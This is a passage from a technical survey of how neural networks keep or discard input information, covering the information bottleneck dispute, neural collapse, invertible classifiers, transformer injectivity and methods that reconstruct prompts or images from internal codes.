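The inequality then places no useful limit on nuisance information. With continuous inputs the limit is infinite, and with 4,096 inputs and a yes-or-no answer it is at least 11 bits. However, a code with infinite I(z;x) can be strongly invariant or not invariant at all. For example, the map (a, b, c) → (a, b + c) has infinite I(z;x) when its inputs are continuous, but its output may contain no information about b − c.

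### The dispute over compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that training finds compressed codes without an explicit penalty. They trained small tanh networks on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs, each made of twelve binary values. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided each neuron's range into 30 bins and counted the inputs in each combination of bins. For a few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the answer. Over a much longer second period, their estimated information about the input declined. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second period the compression phase, attributed it to the randomness of gradient descent, and argued that it explains why deep networks do well on new data. They added that the result needed checking on larger problems.

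Saxe and colleagues soon found counterexamples to each part of this account, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe in their survey. A network with ReLU in place of tanh performed about as well, but only its last layer, which did not use ReLU, showed compression. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed its codes but still did badly on new examples. Compression also appeared when each training step used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness that supposedly caused it.

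Both sides had estimated I(z;x) with methods such as binning, but its true value in the tanh network was always 12 bits. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that the measured curves depended on bin width. With very narrow bins, the estimate for every layer stayed near 12 bits for almost all of training.

With wide bins, the estimate can fall because values cluster, even if they all remain distinct. Suppose one neuron gives four inputs the values 0.11, 0.34, 0.62 and 0.87. Bins of width 0.25 separate all four, so the estimate is 2 bits. After further training, the values might be 0.02, 0.03, 0.96 and 0.97. They now occupy two bins, so the estimate falls to 1 bit. Bins of width 0.001 would separate all four values both times and give 2 bits.

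Goldfeld and colleagues tested whether clustering explained the published curves by building networks in which the information is finite. They added a small amount of random noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement, so that codes closer together than the noise became hard to tell apart. Moderate noise did little harm. On MNIST, a network with a noise level of 0.05 and the same network without noise both averaged 50 errors.

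In the noisy version of the original tanh network, the estimated information rose as the codes spread out and fell as codes of the same class drew together. Goldfeld and colleagues then added a constraint on the weights that kept the neurons away from the flat ends of the tanh curve. The tight clusters and the compression both disappeared, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. This is good evidence that a network can generalise without compression, though it does not show that compression never helps.

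They also examined a larger, deterministic network on MNIST. Even with only two bins per neuron, nearly all of 10,000 images had different activation patterns in every layer, but images of the same digit moved closer together in the later layers.

This accounts for most of the disagreement. In a deterministic network, clustering suppresses the differences between inputs of the same class but does not discard them unless their codes become identical.

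### Measurements since 2025

*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still accepts the older interpretation, treating fitting followed by compression as empirically supported. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) instead takes the failure with ReLU as a reason to revise the theory. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) lists the difficulty of estimation and the uncertain link to generalisation among the remaining objections.

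*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoids the problem of infinite information by using neurons that output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such neurons has 1,024 possible codes, few enough to estimate I(z;x) reliably from 10,000 images. With many more neurons, nearly every image would have its own code and the estimate would merely reflect the number of images, so the analysis is limited to very narrow layers.

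Compression was common across 375 networks and four datasets. In most experiments, information fell at least 25% from its peak by the end of training. One MNIST layer finished only slightly above 3.32 bits, which suggests that its codes had largely collapsed to ten patterns, one per digit. That network classified 96.8% of the test images correctly, so the layer must have held at least roughly 3 bits about the digit. By the reasoning in Achille and Soatto's proof, this leaves only a few tenths of a bit for all nuisances combined, which is about as close to a minimal sufficient code as a trained network could be expected to come.

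Networks with smaller codes did not reliably perform better. The rank correlation between I(z;x) and accuracy ranged from −0.76 in one group of MNIST networks, where smaller codes went with higher accuracy, to 0.86 in a group trained on pictures of clothing, where they went with lower accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest this is partly because a code can shrink by losing either nuisances or information that the task needs.

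*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) extended the compression claim to large language models. It found that a model with 7 billion parameters first gained information about the text and then slowly compressed it, while smaller models compressed it less successfully. Models closer to the theoretical optimum also did better on six benchmarks. The paper's estimator scales every code to the same length, compares it with a set of random directions and assigns it partly to each, which is a form of binning with soft edges. Most of the results also describe the input by single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of the full preceding text. In light of Goldfeld and colleagues' work, these results suggest that the codes become more clustered by direction. That may well help predict performance, but it does not show that the model has made any part of its input unrecoverable.

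It is also hard to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's small input patches from its outputs. In seven of nine image classifiers, among layers that combine neighbouring positions, the share of the patches' variation that the decoder recovered fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. Much of this drop was due to the layers' shapes, since recovery was poorer where the patches varied in many more directions than the layer had outputs.

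Spiridonov and colleagues then compared the trained layers with layers of the same shape that had random weights. The effect of training varied across architectures. Copying the trained weights' preferred directions onto a random layer tended to make its input easier to recover, while copying their relative strengths, or how often each neuron was active, made it harder.

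## What gradient training does to features the task does not need

An optimal code leaves out nuisances because its objective penalizes every bit it keeps. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so what happens to a nuisance depends on how gradient descent changes the weights. In very simple networks, where this can be calculated exactly, a useless feature stays at its initial strength while useful features outgrow it. In experiments on larger networks, the useless feature itself usually weakens, but it rarely vanishes.

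### A network simple enough to solve

Yang and colleagues analyse a linear network with one hidden layer. The encoder maps an input x to the code z = Wx, and the readout takes a weighted sum of the entries of z to give the output. The inputs depend on two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), plus noise. The loss is the squared error of the output plus a penalty on large readout weights, but it does not penalise the encoder's weights W. A larger constant γ makes the penalty weaker.

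Two assumptions make the training solvable. The first is that the readout is always the best one for the current code, as if it learned infinitely faster than the encoder. The second, a symmetry condition, is that shape, colour and their interaction (which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds of object) lie in perpendicular directions in the inputs, the targets and the initial code. Each feature then develops independently of the others.

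Let λ be the strength of one feature in the code, meaning the squared size of the variation it causes there, and let λx and λy be its strengths in the inputs and the targets. With the best readout, the feature contributes λy / (2(1 + γλ)) to the loss. Gradient descent on the encoder then gives

dλ/dt = 2γ · λ · λx · λy / (1 + γλ)²,

where t is training time. Growth is proportional to λ itself because a feature that is nearly absent from the code gives the readout little to work with. The denominator slows growth once the feature is strong, since little error remains to be removed. If the targets do not reflect the feature at all, λy = 0 and the rate is zero. The feature neither grows nor shrinks.

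Suppose that γ and λx are both 1 and that shape and colour both start at a strength of 0.01. The task is to report the shape, so λy is 1 for shape and 0 for colour. Integrating the equation gives the time at which shape reaches a strength λ:

t = (F(λ) − F(0.01)) / 2, with F(λ) = λ²/2 + 2λ + ln λ.

Since F(0.01) = −4.59, F(1) = 2.5 and F(10) = 72.3, shape reaches 1 at t ≈ 3.5 and 10 at t ≈ 38.4, while colour stays at 0.01. By then colour's share of the two features' combined strength has fallen from a half to a thousandth, yet a probe could read colour from the code as well as before. Colour would therefore show a large loss on a measure that divides by the total variation in the code, but no loss on an absolute measure.

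Training permanently leaves behind only features that are completely irrelevant to the task. A third feature that mattered slightly (λy = 0.1) and also started at 0.01 would have reached about 1.15 by t = 38.4, and its strength would eventually approach 32% of shape's.

Yang and colleagues use this model mainly to study what they call abstraction. In their sense, a concept is abstract if changing it moves the code in the same direction in every context, so that the step from red circle to red square is parallel to the step from blue circle to blue square. Abstraction of this kind does not require discarding detail, since a code that lists shape and colour as two separate numbers is perfectly abstract and keeps both.

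### Initial weights and weight decay

In the linear model, an irrelevant feature keeps its initial strength. If shape and colour both start at 1 instead of 0.01, shape reaches 10 at t ≈ 34.9, and colour is then a tenth as strong as shape instead of a thousandth. Small initial weights therefore lead to a code dominated by the task (rich learning), while large ones preserve more of the network's initial random code (lazy learning).

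Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Applied to the encoder at a rate μ, it would add −2μλ to the growth equation. An irrelevant feature has no growth to offset this decay, so it would decline as e^(−2μt). With μ = 0.05, colour would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0002 by t = 38.4, while shape would settle near 3.5, where growth and decay balance. Colour would not reach zero in finite time, so in this model even weight decay suppresses an irrelevant feature without discarding it.

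The rule that irrelevant features do not change is also specific to linear networks. Yang and colleagues extended the analysis to very wide ReLU networks under further symmetry assumptions. In those networks, the interaction of shape and colour could take up a lasting share of the code even when it was absent from the targets, if it was stronger than shape in the inputs.

### Suppressed or merely ignored

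Hermann and Lampinen's probes found irrelevant attributes weakened but still readable after training. They also probed networks before training. A linear probe could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. In a second dataset, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy fell in the later layers of the untrained network too, so part of the decline with depth comes from the architecture.

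Training on one attribute then made the others less readable, which the linear model without decay does not predict. One possible reason is weight decay, which Hermann and Lampinen used for these image classifiers. Another is shared weights, because the linear model keeps features perpendicular, but in a real network a change that strengthens the shape feature may disturb the colour feature.

Training also suppressed features that could predict the label. When shape and colour always matched, so that either was enough to predict the label, colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but shape was much less readable. In two of the three layers examined, shape was less readable than before training. When shape and texture matched, shape was more readable than texture. Untrained networks showed the same order, with colour the easiest to read and texture the hardest.

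The growth equation suggests why, although it does not strictly apply to features that vary together. A feature's growth depends on its strength in the inputs and in the current code, so a feature that starts with an advantage gets further ahead. Once that feature predicts the label, little error is left for the second feature to reduce.

A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one is more reliable. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network 32 binary inputs. Half of them carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which required an exclusive-or (XOR), a test of whether two bits differ. The network relied mainly on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the hard one agreed 90% of the time.

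Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, and more powerful probes did little better. Probes could still recover individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, even bits belonging to a feature that did not predict the label. If two bits are each recovered correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, their XOR is correct only 68% of the time. So a feature can be hard to read because the network never computed it, even though the code retains much of the information about its input bits.

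### Weak features that the task needs

A network may represent a feature weakly even when the task requires it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two independent features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving.

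Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it, so learning order explained only part of the difference. A network can also compute a complicated feature in several ways, so Lampinen and colleagues counted the variation due to every pattern of the four relevant bits. With that broader count and the hard feature learned first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of examples also accounted for less variation than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

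The bias towards easy features has exceptions. When networks were trained to identify colour, texture and shape together, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets favoured shape even though they learned colour first. Small networks trained with dropout and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, sometimes ended with a slight bias towards the hard feature.

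The hard feature was weakly represented but still essential to the output. Shifting the code along that feature's direction reversed the network's answers about it, and left the answers about the easy feature unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. Researchers often simplify a code by keeping only the few directions in which it varies most. In one of these networks, keeping two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance. An investigator could easily mistake this loss for a learned invariance.

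### Less sensitive to deformation, more sensitive to noise

For photographs, a natural candidate for an irrelevant change is a slight, smooth deformation, as if someone had printed the image on rubber and stretched it a little. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, measured how strongly a code reacts to one:

D = mean ‖Φ(τx) − Φ(x)‖² / mean ‖Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₂)‖².

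Here τ is a random deformation, and x₁ and x₂ are two different images. A second measure, G, replaces the deformation with white noise of the same size, which changes every pixel independently at random. Neither the deformation nor the noise alters what the image shows, so if training removed whatever the task does not need, both measures should fall.

In trained networks, the code's sensitivity to deformations (D) falls from layer to layer, while its sensitivity to noise (G) rises. Before training, D does not fall this way. Networks with lower D tend to make fewer errors on new images. More surprisingly, so do networks with higher G. These correlations persisted when the experimenters added some noise to the training images.

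Tomasini and colleagues traced the falling D to two kinds of pooling that networks learn even where the architecture does not impose them. In spatial pooling, a filter gives neighbouring positions similar weights, so its output hardly changes when a detail moves by a pixel. In channel pooling, a later layer combines several filters that respond to transformed versions of the same pattern, such as an edge at different angles. To separate the two, they shuffled the connections between channels but left each filter intact. Sensitivity to deformation relative to noise still fell with depth, but less than before, so both kinds of pooling contributed.

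A toy task explains the rise in G, the sensitivity to noise. Each image has two bright pixels, and the network must decide whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold. Distances on either side of the threshold differ enough that moving a pixel by one position never changes the answer. Networks trained on this task developed nearly uniform filters, which spread each pixel's influence over a region whose width, A, grows with depth. For filters that move one pixel at a time, the theory predicts that D, the sensitivity to deformation, falls as 1/A² and G rises in proportion to A.

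Averaging normally cancels noise, but ReLU interferes with this by setting negative values to zero before the later layers sum them. The sum of 100 independent noise values with mean zero and standard deviation 1 is typically about 10 in size, because positive and negative values largely cancel. With the negative values set to zero, the sum is about 40. In the journal version of the paper, Tomasini, Petrini and Cagnetta (2023) report that tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically, drastically reduced the sensitivity to noise.

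Training can therefore make a network less sensitive to one irrelevant change through a mechanism that makes it more sensitive to another. The paper's title refers to losing spatial information, but a low D shows only that the code changes little under small displacements, which a probe might still recover.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers trained for a long time often come close to removing every difference within a class. In *neural collapse*, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, the last hidden layer's codes for all training images of a class converge toward their mean. The class means become equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. Complete collapse would leave a code that identifies only a training image's class, much like the minimal code of information theory.

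*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, if the loss includes a penalty on large weights, the weights with the lowest possible loss produce approximate collapse in these two architectures. The approximation improves with depth. For a given readout, all examples of a class have the same ideal code. The penalty on the weights needed to move them there could prevent them from reaching it, but depth makes this penalty small.

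The reason is that each layer in these networks adds a small change to its input. L layers can multiply a number by e if each multiplies it by roughly 1 + 1/L. Each layer's weight is then about 1/L, so the sum of the squared weights is about L · (1/L)² = 1/L, or 0.1 for ten layers and 0.01 for a hundred. A deep network can therefore rearrange the training examples while adding almost nothing to the sum of its squared weights.

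The theorem describes the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. But in experiments on digits, small photographs and film reviews, networks of 2 to 34 blocks showed tighter collapse as depth increased. For blocks with two weight matrices in sequence, the theorem also requires a penalty that weakens with depth. Súkeník and colleagues do not expect such collapse when language models learn to predict text, because a passage can have many continuations and so does not belong to a single class.

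Collapse makes a code less useful for other tasks. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained classifiers on 100 kinds of object and then trained probes on their codes for eight other datasets, including flowers, birds and aircraft. They designed the networks so that a late layer would collapse and an earlier one would not. In VGG17, a convolutional network, probes on the collapsed layer misclassified 66.4% of images from the new datasets, compared with 41.9% for the earlier layer. The collapsed layer was better, however, at detecting unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 87.6% for the earlier layer. A ResNet and a vision transformer showed the same pattern.

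Layers at different depths differ in more than their degree of collapse, so comparing codes at the same depth is more informative. When Harun and colleagues changed how the earlier layers of VGG17 normalise their activity, the code used for transfer collapsed less and its error on the new datasets fell from 52.0% to 41.9%. Error on the original classes barely changed, at 12.5% and 12.6%, so it gave almost no indication of how much other information the code had kept. The change in normalisation may also have helped transfer in other ways.

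*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) takes a more favourable view of collapse. It acknowledges that a code trained on broad classes may lose the differences needed for finer ones, as when a network trained to recognise dogs must later distinguish breeds. But it regards collapse in the final layer as compatible with good transfer, citing among other things a method that enforces collapse there and controls it in earlier layers. Harun and colleagues' design does the same, and its good transfer results come from the earlier layer. The two positions are therefore less opposed than they sound, because a network can collapse in its final layer and still transfer well if the new task uses a layer before the collapse.

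*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that when an encoder is trained without labels, learning a new task from a few examples requires small variation within each class only along the directions that separate the classes. If two class means lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), for example, a wide vertical spread within each class does not make the classes overlap, so the representation can keep that variation for other tasks.

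### Invariance outside the training data

Collapse describes the codes of training examples, and the growth equation contains only the strengths of features in the training set. We cannot use either to predict how a network will treat a familiar transformation of an unfamiliar kind of input.

Moskalev and colleagues tested this by gradually blending rotated digits into rotated pictures of clothing. One network had learned invariance from rotated examples, and blending in even a little clothing made its class probabilities change much more under rotation. A network with rotation built into its weights and one trained with an explicit penalty on changes in its scores both stayed nearly invariant throughout.

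The penalty supplies what the ordinary loss lacks. For a linear network h(x) = Wx and a rotated input gx, let e = x − gx be the difference that rotation makes. Gradient descent on the penalty alone gives

dW/dt = −W e eᵀ,

so the response to the difference, We, decays exponentially towards zero. Under the classification loss alone, by contrast, a network that already labels every orientation correctly has little reason to bring their codes together.

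Moskalev and colleagues claim that the penalty has a side effect of making the network less sensitive to all inputs. Their proof covers only this linear case and shows only that the network's greatest sensitivity cannot increase. The broader claim rests on their experiments, in which that sensitivity was considerably lower with the penalty for both rotations and sideways shifts.

Large models trained on far more varied images also depend on familiarity. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs of images. In one test, the models had to judge whether two characters were the same regardless of size. Every model scored at least 98% on printed Latin letters, but between 74% and 83% on handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. The smallest characters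 were shrunk to a tenth of their original height, which may have removed some detail. But the models scored above 95% on handwritten English letters at the same sizes, so lost detail is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The rotation results support the familiarity account less clearly. When asked whether rotating one image could produce the other, five of the six models did better on photographs than on sketches, as predicted, while the sixth recognised fewer than 1% of the rotated pairs of either kind. But GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of rotated characters from the 50 scripts and only 53% of rotated printed Latin letters. Answering also requires more than invariance, since a model must compare two images and report how they are related. Most models answered "no" far too often, yet named the objects in rotated pictures almost perfectly.

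Qiu and colleagues then placed two solved examples before the question. For Malayalam characters, the share of rotated pairs that GPT-5.2 recognised rose from 34% to 85%, while its correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%. Since the examples did not change the model's weights, much of the information needed to match the characters must already have been available.

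## Networks that lose almost nothing: invertible classifiers and language models

Training tends to weaken the features a task does not need, but it rarely removes them. A network might therefore be useful even if it keeps all inputs distinct until its last step. One image classifier is designed to do this, and a theorem implies that most language models do it by default, at least in exact arithmetic. How much this matters in practice depends on how far apart the codes of different inputs are and how precisely a computer stores them.

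### A classifier that runs backwards

*i-RevNet* (2018) introduced an image classifier with layers that a computer can undo exactly. Each layer splits its numbers into two halves, a and b, and returns

(b, a + F(b)),

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. The output contains b, so one can compute F(b) and subtract it to get a. This works even if F merges inputs. If F squares its input, for example, the pair (5, −3) becomes (−3, 14). Squaring loses the sign of −3, but the layer also passes −3 on unchanged, so a must be 14 − 9 = 5.

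Pooling would destroy information, so the network instead lowers its resolution by moving the four values in each 2-by-2 block of positions into separate channels. One version carries 150,528 numbers from the image to the end of these layers. It then averages each of 3,072 channels over 49 positions, applies a ReLU and computes 1,000 class scores.

This version misclassified 26.7% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. A wider version, also injective up to the final averaging, matched ResNet-50's 24.7% but needed 181 million parameters instead of 26 million. A classifier must merge inputs because its output is one of 1,000 labels, but these results show that it can delay merging until the last few operations and still do well on new images. Researchers have since used invertible classifiers to study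 excess invariance.

The network discards no nuisances before the averaging, but it still suppresses them, responding only weakly to most changes in its input. *i-RevNet* reports how strongly the final code responded to small changes in a typical photograph, along 150,528 perpendicular directions. The 1,000 most influential directions accounted for about 80% of the total squared response, and the top 10,000 for 97%. A typical response outside the top 10,000 was about 60 times weaker than one in the top 1,000. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's code also became steadily more accurate with depth, as they did in an ordinary ResNet.

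Undoing the layers one by one returned photographs with a relative error of about three parts in a million, close to rounding error. This accuracy depends on starting from the exact code the network computed, because an error in one of the weak directions would grow considerably on the way back to the image.

It is harder to tell whether an ordinary network is invertible. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) describes an attempt to reconstruct inputs from the codes of standard ResNets. This worked for ResNets trained on MNIST but not for those trained on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. The reconstruction algorithm repeatedly corrects a guess, and it may fail to converge even when only one input fits the code, so the failure on CIFAR does not prove that any two images shared a code.

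### Why two prompts almost never share a code

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in a prompt. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that position. The model predicts the next token from the last hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts have different last hidden states, with probability one over the random initial weights.

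The result is surprising because several components of a transformer, on their own, can give different inputs the same output. Layer normalisation, for instance, shifts and rescales a list of numbers to a standard mean and spread, so it gives (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) the same output.

The proof fixes two prompts and varies the weights. A toy model shows the idea. Suppose that the model numbers its tokens and gives a two-token prompt the code

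z = w₁ · (first token) + w₂ · (second token).

The prompt (1, 2) has the code w₁ + 2w₂, and the prompt (2, 1) has the code 2w₁ + w₂. The two codes are equal only if w₁ = w₂, which is a line in the plane of possible weights. A line has no area, so weights drawn at random from a normal distribution have zero probability of falling on it.

In a transformer, the weights at which two prompts collide form a more complicated set, but Nikolaou and colleagues show that it usually has no volume either (it has measure zero). This is because the squared distance between the two hidden states is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products, exponentials and the other operations in a standard transformer have this property, and combining them preserves it. If a real-analytic function is zero throughout some region, however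 small, it is zero everywhere, so two prompts collide either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero.

To rule out that the two prompts collide under every setting of the weights, it is enough to find one setting that separates them. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can pass the last token's embedding, the list of numbers representing it, through to the end. If they differ only earlier, the weights can use an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, to copy the first differing token to the last position.

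The argument so far covers only one pair of prompts. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts, and therefore finitely many pairs. A finite union of measure-zero sets also has measure zero, so random initial weights almost surely separate all prompts at once.

Training might still move the weights to a collision. Suppose the loss in the toy model is ½(w₁ − w₂)². A gradient descent step of size η multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 1 − 2η. If η = ½, a single step moves every starting point onto the line where the prompts collide. We can detect this risk by checking whether the determinant of the step's Jacobian, which measures how the step rescales areas, is zero. Here the determinant is 1 − 2η, which is zero when η = ½.

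For transformers with the usual cross-entropy loss and step sizes between 0 and 1, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this determinant is nonzero for at least some weights. Since it is also real-analytic, it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Outside that set, a step can stretch or squeeze a region of weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

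The theorem does not cover the limit of infinitely many training steps. With η = 0.1, each step in the toy model reduces the difference between the weights by a fifth, so after 100 steps an initial difference of 1 has shrunk to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The two prompts still have different codes, but the codes are almost identical.

### Networks outside the theorem

ReLU is not real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative inputs but not for positive ones. Suppose the code for an input x is ReLU(wx), with a single weight w. The inputs 1 and 2 then have the same code whenever w is negative, which is half of all possible weights. GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses instead, gives them the same code only when w is 0 or about −0.51.

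An engineer could also force a collision by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Random initialisation makes an exact tie practically impossible, but training can produce embeddings that are almost indistinguishable. *TIDE* (2026) reports that rare tokens get too little training signal and end up with weak, noisy embeddings. In a model with about a billion parameters, swapping certain tokens changed the hidden state very little until the last few layers.

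Rounding is the exception that affects every real model, because computers store numbers with limited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately and to other smooth training methods, but it excludes low-precision updates and clipping (capping large weights or gradients), both of which are common in practice.

### Collision tests and prompt recovery

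Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six trained language models. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts from sources such as web pages, Wikipedia and computer code, which gave about 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Hidden states also become longer in deeper layers, so the larger distance does not mean that those layers separate prompts better. When von Strauss divided distances by the typical length of the hidden states, the separation was roughly stable from layer to layer.

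In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues chose ten prompts with especially similar hidden states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared about 343 billion pairs of the resulting hidden states. Again they found no collisions. But the compared prompts differed in their last token, which feeds directly into the last hidden state. A model is less likely to lose this difference than a difference in the middle of a long text.

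The same paper describes an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed, tries tokens at the second position, and continues to the end. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a prompt of 20 tokens requires at most about a million trials, even though there are some 10⁹⁴ such prompts.

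SIPIT recovered all 20 tokens of each of 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average when it used gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and over an hour when it tried them in random order. The theorem guarantees that only one prompt produces a given last hidden state, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work the design of an efficient search that uses that state alone.

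A method can fail to recover a prompt even when the hidden states determine it. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) adjusted a continuous stand-in for each token and replaced it with a real token only at the end of the search. When they checked up to 2,000 candidates for each token, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps, they recovered 97.5%. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. SIPIT made no errors on the 100 prompts they used to compare the two methods directly.

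Nikolaou and colleagues infer that if a probe or an inversion method fails on a language model, the cause is not missing information. This is true in exact arithmetic, where information counts as present even if it survives only in digits far past the decimal point. Neither a probe nor the model's own later layers could make much use of information stored there.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the theorem to a model's output probabilities in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. With unlimited data, a model's responses would therefore identify the hidden instruction that produced them. In their experiments, a model instructed to love a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers. From 10,000 such responses, their method reconstructed an instruction that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, although the wording differed from the original. Seven of the eight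 other methods they tried never named it.

### A finite set in a continuous space

Even a very simple model can give every input in a finite set a different code. The toy model's code is a single number, and for almost any w₁ and w₂, even without training, that number is different for each of the 2.5 billion two-token prompts that GPT-2's vocabulary allows. The theorem for transformers also holds before training begins, so we cannot use it to determine which features training has strengthened or suppressed, or whether those features affect the output.

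Continuous inputs are different, because no continuous map from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one is injective. This follows from a theorem that Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century. A network that turns 150,528 continuous pixel values into 2,048 numbers must therefore map some different inputs to the same output, whatever its weights.

Digital images seem to fall under both results. Each pixel value in an 8-bit image is a whole number from 0 to 255, so images of a given size form a finite set, as prompts do. They are also points in a continuous space in which the network has to merge inputs. An image with two pixels, a and b, shows how both can be true. Let its code be

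z = a + √2 · b.

In the continuous plane, this code gives the same value to all points on any line where a + √2 · b is constant. But because √2 is irrational, no such line passes through two points with whole-number coordinates, so all 65,536 possible 8-bit images have different codes.

But some of these codes are very close together. The images (239, 0) and (0, 169) have their bright pixel on opposite sides, but their codes are 239 and about 239.002. Since all codes lie between 0 and 616, rounding them to one decimal place leaves at most 6,157 different values, so at least 59,000 of the 65,536 images share a rounded code with another image.

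The same argument applies to full-sized images. In exact arithmetic, a smooth network with a code of 2,048 numbers could, for almost all weights, give every 8-bit image its own code, as long as for each pair of images some setting of the weights produces different codes. This is impossible if the computer stores the code in 32-bit numbers, because there are far more possible images than possible codes. We can't tell from this count how much of an actual photograph survives in its code, so researchers have to try to reconstruct photographs from their codes.

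### Recovering photographs from codes and scores

A classifier's output scores retain much more information about an image than its class. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reconstructed photographs of 64 by 64 pixels from the 1,000 scores of ResNet-152. They trained a generator network to turn the scores and some random numbers into an image, against a second network that estimated whether the image looked real and matched the scores. They did this for an ordinary ResNet-152 and for a robust one, trained on images with small changes designed to mislead it.

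The reconstructions preserved colour, texture and much of the background, but not the scene's left-right orientation, the exact positions of objects, or the number of objects of each kind. The classifiers were trained on mirrored and shifted copies of photographs, which may explain the loss of orientation and position.

The scores also carried information about the image that did not affect the class probabilities. Adding the same constant to all scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so training does not reward the network for linking the constant to anything in the image. In the robust network, however, changing the constant altered the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. Teterwak and colleagues confirmed the link without the generator by changing the brightness of photographs. The constant that best accounted for the resulting change in scores varied steadily with brightness.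 The link was weaker in the ordinary network.

How much information a network appears to keep depends on the decoder used to reconstruct its inputs. Four people compared reconstructions from the same robust network and judged the new method's images closer to the originals than an older decoder's in 87.5% of cases. The classifier had therefore kept some of the information it seemed to have discarded, and the older decoder had failed to recover it.

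A powerful generator can also add convincing but invented detail. When Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions back through the robust classifier, it assigned the original class to only 54% of them, even among photographs it had first classified correctly. The other reconstructions lie outside the original's decision preimage, so their scores must differ from the original's, however similar the images look.

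Earlier layers allow much more accurate reconstruction, even from damaged codes. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, reversed the idea of a preimage by considering all the codes from which a given method can recover one input. They call this set the input's readout representation:

{z : π(z) = x},

where π is the recovery method, not the remaining layers of the network. To see how far the set extends, they added random noise to an image's code and then searched for the image whose code best matched the noisy one. They measured differences by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation. In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, they recovered images to within a distance of 0.1 even when the noisy code was 0.7 away from the original. The two codes then had a correlation of only 0.3.

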